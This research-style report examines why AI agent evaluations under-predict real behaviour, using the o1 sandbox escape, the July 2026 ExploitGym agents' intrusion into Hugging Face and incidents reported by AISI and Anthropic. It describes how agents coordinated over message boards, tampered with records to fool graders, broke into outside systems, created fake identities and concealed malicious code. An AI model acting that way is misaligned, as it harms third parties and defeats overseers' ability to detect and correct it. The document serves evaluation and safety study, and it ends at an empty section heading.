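# Why evaluations under-predict what AI agents do, and how to design better ones

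## What an agent evaluation predicts, and how an agent can exceed it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a set of files, so that it can act over many steps instead of answering once. Before an agent is released, its developer and sometimes outside testers evaluate it by setting it tasks and recording what it does. They use the record to judge how it will behave with real users and systems. Agents have repeatedly done more in these tests than the testers expected.

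An early case dates from September 2024, when OpenAI was testing its o1 models on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the contestant attacks a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the company's report on the models' tests and risks, describes one attempt by a version of o1-preview that had not yet had its final safety training. A bug kept the challenge from starting, so the task was impossible as set. While looking for the cause, the model found that a configuration mistake had left the host machine accessible, and it used that access to get the flag.

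OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from models. The mistake had opened a boundary that the company did not rely on for security. But OpenAI also saw elements of "power seeking" in the episode, because when the goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and used them to reach it. The same document rated o1's cybersecurity risk "Low". The rating was based on how many challenges the models could solve. With 12 attempts at each, o1-preview after safety training solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. A model that solves few challenges could still be resourceful when stuck, and a count of solved challenges does not measure that.

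Later cases have been far larger. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes one from July 2026, in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Agent, harness, sandbox, run

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software and standing instructions around it that supply its tools, memory and limits. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can make a large difference. METR, a research nonprofit that tested o1-preview before its release, found that the model did worse than publicly available models in a simple harness and about as well as the best of them in a harness adapted to it. Technical settings that seem minor matter too. El Filali and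 Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count prompt formats, inference settings and the execution context as part of what an evaluation measures.

Testers usually put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from having outside effects. This isolation can fail, as it partly did in the o1 case.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Anthropic calls it a trial, and recommends several per task because a model's output varies between trials. It distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If a booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For this report the transcript often matters more, because a grader that checked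 only whether o1 had produced the flag would have recorded an ordinary success.

### What capability tests, propensity tests and red-teaming ask

Capability is what an agent can do when it tries and has adequate means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar philosophical definition: a system has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The framework also distinguishes having a capability from displaying it on a given occasion, so a failed capability test is hard to interpret. After about two weeks with the o1 models, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities, because a small amount of work on the harness had substantially improved their performance and many of the remaining failures looked potentially fixable.

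Propensity is how often an agent does something, in given conditions, without being asked to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what the subject can do with what it "tends" to do. In the standard model from educational testing, the probability of success on a task always rises with ability. It is given by σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the task's difficulty, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replaced that curve with the product of two, one rising past a lower limit and one falling past an upper limit, so that success is likely only between the limits. For example, an agent can lose money by being too cautious to take a good bet or not cautious enough to refuse a bad one.

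Researchers nudged six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of traits such as risk aversion. They found that a propensity estimated on one set of questions predicted answers on another, and that propensity and capability together predicted answers better than either alone. The questions were easy multiple-choice items, very different from the work of an agent with a command line. Still, persistence in agents fits this pattern rather well. An agent that stops at the first failed connection is useless, and o1 was somewhat too persistent on the broken challenge.

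The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A successful attack proves that someone who tries can make the system misbehave. The share of attacks that succeed is a poor guide to how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use, because the attackers chose the inputs.

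Testers can use the same scenario for either kind of measurement. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which an agent has a short, ordinary task and an opportunity to pursue another goal covertly. A scenario measures whether agents do this voluntarily when testers leave out the other goal and any hint about pursuing it, and whether agents can do it when testers include them. Adding a long-term goal made all five agents much more likely to act covertly, although some covert behaviour appeared without any such factor. The rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during a trial with a goal and a light hint.

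### The prediction inside a test result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes safety evaluation as inferring from test performance how a system will behave in deployment conditions the test did not include. A report that an agent stayed within bounds in every run therefore implies a prediction, usually unwritten, that the agent will not leave them in deployment, or will do so too rarely to matter. Kaur says this inference requires a sample large enough to tell a real difference from noise, test inputs that resemble those of deployment, and a pass that reflects a lasting property of the system and not familiarity with the test. Testers who never state the prediction may not think to check these conditions.

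In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave. They took real conversations from an earlier model's users, had the new model write the next reply, counted the misbehaviour, and compared the counts with what happened after release. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

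From here on, under-prediction means that an evaluation's implied estimate of how often a behaviour occurs, or how severe it is, falls below what later happens. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Had the environments matched perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Their data were mainly single chat replies. An agent takes many actions in an environment that changes as it acts, so a simulation can differ from reality in more ways.

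### Escalation, and who asked for it

An agent escalates when it goes beyond the access, tools, targets or goals its task gave it. The definition leaves out motive, as it should, because an intrusion still affects its victim even when a mistake may excuse the agent. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which the models were supposed to have no internet connection but had one because of a configuration mistake. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

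The definition requires someone to have settled what the task gave, which is harder than it sounds. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge in which agents attacked simulated networks and had live internet access so that they could fetch tools. The instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify what the agents could do on the open internet. Agents acted against real people and organisations, and AISI later listed the omission as a possible contributing cause. It classed the actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and the task did not require them. That criterion is reasonable, but it would be better to set it before the first run, so that testers do not have to decide afterwards which actions were unsanctioned.

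Behaviour is spontaneous when neither the user, the tester nor the task instructions requested it. In the broken challenge, OpenAI asked the model for the flag but nobody asked it to use the host machine, so its use of the host was spontaneous even though OpenAI had set the goal. If an attacker persuades an agent to leak a file, the leak is not spontaneous, but it does show that the agent can be steered into leaking.

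Some tests fall between these cases. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, strongly nudged o1-preview to pursue a goal, then let it find a file showing that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes behaved as the developers wished during testing so that it could pursue the goal it had been given later. The deception was spontaneous in that nobody told the model to deceive, but the testers had built the conditions to draw it out. Hints blur the distinction further. In the *SchemeArena* tests, some models schemed nearly every time after a light hint, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. A rate of spontaneous behaviour therefore means little without a description of the test conditions.

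### How a clean test and a bad year can both be true

A simple product shows how an evaluation can come out clean and still be followed by trouble:

expected escalations = runs × chance that a run contains an out-of-scope route × chance that the agent tries it × chance that it succeeds

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. An out-of-scope route is any way for an agent to reach something the task did not grant, such as the host access in the o1 case. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

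| | 500 test runs | 1 million runs in use | 1 million runs, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run contains a route | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Agent tries it | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Attempt succeeds | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Expected escalations | 0.01 | 20 | 500 |

In the test, 500 runs contain 10 routes, the agent makes 0.1 attempts on them on average, and a tenth of attempts succeed, so the testers have about a 1% chance of seeing an escalation. The second column differs from the first only in the number of runs, which is large enough to produce 20 escalations. The newer model tries routes five times as often and each attempt is five times as likely to succeed, so its total is 25 times higher. Yet if the testers gave the newer model the same 500 runs, they would expect 0.25 escalations and would see none about 78% of the time.

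The kinds of test described earlier help estimate different factors. A propensity test helps estimate how often the agent tries, and a capability test how often an attempt succeeds. Red-teaming can find routes and show what the agent does when pushed towards one. Substituting one figure for another gives a meaningless result, for instance when a tester treats the success rate of agents told to escape as the rate at which agents escape. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly sorts its evidence about AI companies' internal agents into means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). These categories leave out the number of runs, which is often the factor that changes most between a test and a release.

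The factors are not independent, so multiplying them is safe only if they all describe the same runs. Suppose half of all routes are in broken tasks, as o1's was, and the agent tries a route only when it is stuck. If it tries 2% of the routes in broken tasks and none in the others, it tries 1% overall. Suppose also that its attempts would succeed 20% of the time in the broken tasks and never in the others, which averages 10%. A tester who measured the two averages separately would forecast 20 escalations in a million runs, but the true figure would be 40. Sandboxes also make the forecast too low, because their builders try to remove routes that a real company's network may be full of.

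The runs are also not independent, because one agent's escalation can give another agent a route. OpenAI reported that in the AISI evaluation, its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another lab's agent had left in public view.

The count also treats every escalation alike, whether it is o1 on a broken exercise or an attack on a stranger's server.

The last factor, which is not part of the product, is the chance that anyone notices. If reviewers catch half of the 20 escalations in the second column, the record will contain 10. If nobody reads the logs, it will contain none and look the same as the record of a well-behaved agent. The AISI evaluation began on 25 July 2026. Three days later, on 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the activity within roughly an hour. Its investigation then found 19 unsanctioned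 actions in 10 of the 122 runs, about 8%. Some of the actions achieved nothing, so the 8% is closer to a rate of attempts than a rate of successes.

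## The ExploitGym evaluation of July 2026: what was expected and what the agents did

AISI noticed its agents' activity three days into testing. In the Hugging Face incident earlier that month, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eight days after the first intrusion. That incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical account and let three outside researchers read roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs.

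### What OpenAI planned

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how capable a model is at hacking and what safeguards it needs before release. Each task gives the agent a flawed program and asks it to retrieve a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the instructions allowed the agent to exploit only one specified flaw and stated that any other approach would count as a failure. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

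Several models took the test, but nearly all the agents in the attack ran on two of them. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents.

OpenAI reduced the safeguards deliberately. In its products, programs called classifiers block high-risk hacking requests, a system prompt encourages coding agents to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI switched off the classifiers because it wanted to estimate the model's maximum ability, and a test with them on would have measured the classifiers as well as the model. The agents also ran without the product's system prompts and reviewer. Leaving out the reviewer is harder to justify, since one that only raised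 alarms would not have lowered any score. Some agents could also use far more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for reasoning than OpenAI's customers get.

With those safeguards gone, safety depended on isolation. Each run had its own sandbox without direct internet access. Agents could fetch any extra software a task needed from an internal package service. OpenAI expected that agents could not reach the internet or each other, and that anything they did would therefore stay inside the test. But all the agents used the same package service, and it could connect to the outside.

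### Warnings before the attack

The problems began during training, well before the July test. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to break into the package service to get online. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file behind.

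On 12 May another agent was missing a file for its own task and left a note on the service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own. The service became a message board, which the agents could use without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service, and tips from the board, to get onto the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any response.

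Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service on 26 June. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. The alert may have looked like a false alarm because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, but the responders had also found the message board, which was not normal.

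On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic that the service went down. Responders then discovered the administrator takeover, took the service offline, and rebuilt it, fixing the flaws they knew about. They treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see the significance of agents communicating, so the repair did not change the agents' behaviour. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

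The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's staff had not noticed the misbehaviour for weeks. According to OpenAI's later account, staff saw the message board at least twice, in May and in June, but did not stop the runs in response.

### The attack and its discovery

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Wijk and colleagues traced that week's main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. The agent asked for ideas in a message it left on the package service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

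Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They did not submit these flags because the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect a grader that would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting what they had. That score would have greatly overstated their hacking skill and shown nothing about the board. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the check they expected. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions on a small scale, apparently to deceive the automated grader rather than people.

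The search for information about the grader led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs.

| Date | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | New ExploitGym runs start | OpenAI approves the restart |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards | |
| 10 July | One agent finds 14 Hugging Face logins exposed online and posts them on the board | |
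| 11 July | Agents extract files from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands there | |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access; many runs end at the same moment, for unknown reasons | |
| 13 July | Agents copy private code | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affects its data |
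| 19 July | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses the incident |

About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first compromised server to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face ended the attack before OpenAI knew about it. By then it was already fading, because many runs had stopped early on 12 July.

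The alert on 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face break-in. Agents running on another internal model had found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator control of the package service. That day agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. While clearing up, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service, so it might have made the connection by itself. But if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI would probably have learned of the Hugging Face break-in even later.

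### What the agents wrote about scope

Misunderstood instructions are a poor explanation for what the agents did here, although AISI listed a gap in its instructions as a possible cause of what its own agents did. The investigators read the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and found that agents often described what they were doing as outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

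Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, too few to estimate how often such reasoning occurred. Outsiders also cannot check the wording of the instructions, because OpenAI did not publish the prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

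Some agents raised ethical objections in the transcripts, but these rarely changed anything. One agent identified the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and did not take part. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but kept using the stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a fourth refused because this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. Judging by its handle, the fourth agent had also found the stolen logins. It apparently considered deceiving a person worse than breaking into a company's servers, which its testers probably did not predict.

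No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. This is weak evidence that the agents were unwilling to report, because OpenAI's test apparently gave them no obvious channel for reporting and so could not show whether they would have used one. Still, the agents that said they had no way to report did not look for one, although they had looked for ways around nearly every other obstacle.

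The agents' motives are less certain. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since they could already produce the flags. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The two aims overlap a good deal, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. Either way, the agents were after a passing grade and need not have been hostile to Hugging Face.

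Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would likely end their runs, and with them their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, but other agents urged it on, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A tester who assumes that each agent pursues only its own score would not expect this.

### Why it happened, according to OpenAI

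OpenAI names three conditions: impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, a larger share than OpenAI's 22%. Both figures could be right if models sometimes got the flag by another route. The trigger resembles the one in the broken o1 challenge two years earlier, but this time the agents were far more capable and there were many more of them. Testers can often count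 unsolved tasks from past results before a new run, which makes this one of the easier precautions the case suggests.

OpenAI also found that the share of agents using the board rose with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much agents can reason. Comparisons between tasks can't easily separate difficulty from running time, because agents work longer on hard tasks. OpenAI chose the reasoning effort, so this result is closer to an experiment. It also means that the large budgets OpenAI used to find the models' maximum ability made escalation more likely, and that the same test with smaller budgets would probably have shown less of it.

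The effect of other agents is clearest on 11 July. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the Hugging Face effort when one of them showed that its servers would give up files. Participation then climbed above 90%. (The arithmetic of agents influencing one another belongs with the estimation of rare behaviour, later in this report.)

The missing safeguards also mattered. In early results from a test that OpenAI built after the incident, agents compromised outside infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often with the company's product harness and system prompt as without them. The section on what agents choose to do covers this experiment.

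Training had also taught the models some of this behaviour by rewarding it. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social-media site with a particular "updated" time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that it had more privileges than intended, used them to change the time, and received the reward. In another task, an agent was rewarded for copying the hidden program it was meant to recreate.

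OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents not meant to have it, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted incidents of communication would have shown almost no change.

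### A sudden escalation or a gradual one

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That combination may have been rare, but the individual conditions were not. More than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI itself had chosen the large budgets, and agents had used message boards since May.

Agents had also used Hugging Face before July. On 13 May a training agent with permitted internet access searched the site for a missing file, using a stranger's exposed login token. On 26 May agents used such tokens to create a repository on the site and run a small program there that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. It is still a close precedent, because agents that lacked something for a task had gone to Hugging Face and used other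 people's credentials to get it. By the end of May most elements of the July attack had appeared in some form, except the break-in itself.

Closing the first message board did not undo what the agents had learned. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained during the weeks when the board and the unintended internet access were available. Its agents found a new way to exchange messages within about a day of the restart.

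The tendency built up over months, but the damage came in three days. Before 11 July, agents made many attempts but caused little visible harm outside OpenAI. Then one method worked, hundreds of agents learned of it through the board, and the harm became much more severe. An evaluator who tracked only harm to outsiders would have missed two months of attempts and had almost nothing to report on 10 July.

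That conclusion relies partly on hindsight. OpenAI found the trends in training after it had improved its search methods and already knew what to look for. The trends come from a training run that ended in an incident, and OpenAI does not report whether runs without an incident showed the same rise. If they did, the rise would be a poor warning sign. The dated events are stronger evidence, because staff saw some of them as they happened. They also qualify OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but an alert did reach staff on 27 June, and they let the run continue.

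### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood (Wijk and colleagues) published their findings on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI investigated itself with help from outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, which it brought in to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to verify its claims. Much of what the public knows about training, the events of May and the takeover on 19 July therefore depends on OpenAI's own account.

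OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The team agreed to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed.

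A month earlier, according to The Decoder, METR had called on AI companies to log incidents of this kind and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The agreement did not cover three topics from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. These topics are more useful for predicting what agents will do next than the ones it did cover.

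Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, so they could not change one condition at a time and see whether its behaviour changed. OpenAI said that it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model. The team could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

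They had six days on site over three visits, instead of the two originally planned. On the original schedule, they would have described a simpler event. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Only on the third did they receive a set that captured a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Cotra told the New York Times, in a story The Indian Express ran as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day there.

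The team could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in that time, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. For example, its analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it sent malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because the team could check them against a large copy of the board, but explanations of why the agents acted as they did are less reliable.

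Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, criticized the terms of the outside investigation, saying it had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the takeover of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that AI companies can give investigators access because investigators already get it to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also protect their intellectual property.

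METR had answered part of this in advance. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they had been aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said these considerations had influenced judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI said it would use what it had learned to improve its support for future investigations.

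The footnote's candor gives some reason to trust the answers the team published. It does not answer Shlegeris's objection, which concerns the questions nobody outside OpenAI could examine. Wijk and colleagues list those omissions themselves, so the disagreement is mainly about whether limited access is worth accepting. Here it produced findings that OpenAI's own report lacks, including the number of agents involved, their reasoning about scope, and the mistaken belief about the grader. These findings seem to justify accepting limited access, provided readers do not mistake the result for a full inquiry.

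The dispute continued into November, when OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI would still control much of what the assessors could see and, in some cases, which staff they could speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. METR had said in October that outside evaluators should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

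## How often agents have exceeded what their evaluators expected

The Hugging Face attack shows how far agents can go beyond a task, but we can't estimate how often they do it from one case. In the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, AISI and Anthropic each published a count of similar behaviour and the number of runs it came from. Other organisations have published lists of incidents, but we can't calculate a rate from them because the number of runs is unknown.

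### AISI's 122 runs

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models in July 2026 to compare a new simulated network with an existing one, with the developers' classifiers switched off. AISI did not anticipate that the agents would use their internet access against real people.

In the most serious of the 19 unsanctioned actions, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people to try to get them or their coding tools to run the files. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and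 used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. But AISI also wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on a person paying attention.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did 43 of the 122 runs and took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did 35 runs and took the other two actions, both in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's runs (21%) contained an unsanctioned action, compared with one of Sol's (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The overall figure of 8% depends on AISI's mix of models and would have been quite different with another mix.

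AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also misled the agent into believing it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. This resembles the broken o1 challenge and the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, but it is only part of the explanation, because some agents overstepped when they could have completed the task as intended, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also pointed out.

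AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude, the company's family of models, could have obtained internet access. In six of them, which made up three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. The prompts all told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

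In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise. It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

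In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the first search had overlooked, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, now spanning seven runs, and nothing else of similar severity.

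That is fairly reassuring about the rest of the 481 million, though Claude did the second pass. In separate tests, Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was a simulation.

The website break-in that OpenAI reported also happened during Irregular's tests. Irregular told OpenAI about it on 29 July, and found that the model had then used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI's account does not include the number of runs. METR (2026), which runs many evaluations of its own, wrote in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

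### Lists that have no denominator

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October, but most were from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

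Each of the 19 reports can cover one event or many. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes one that covers 27 separate summaries in which a model had inserted instructions to itself, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge its assumptions, so further examples of a familiar behaviour may never appear on the list, however common it has become.

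METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 18 come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR included only the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the Anthropic cases concern a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. These counts are very weak evidence of which developer's models behave worst, because a developer that describes its incidents in detail supplies more entries.

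METR's catalogue is more useful for judging severity. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The remaining list comes from ordinary users. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't share) outside the laboratory. They collected more than 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, using posts on X that contained screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They scored the likely ones out of nine and kept those with at least five points. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents, some of them covert and some only related to scheming, such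 as an agent ignoring a direct instruction.

The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. Posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject seems to explain only part of the increase. But neither figure accounts for how much more people were using agents by March, or how much more work each agent was doing. Incidents could have risen fivefold while the chance of one in any given run stayed the same. Dividing 698 by 183,420 does not give that chance either, because the researchers had searched for posts containing words associated with scheming.

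OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, recorded over 300 incidents in July, nearly double the number in June. This later figure has the same weakness, because the Hugging Face attack also became public in July, so many more people would have been watching for such behaviour and posting about it.

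### Rates of cheating

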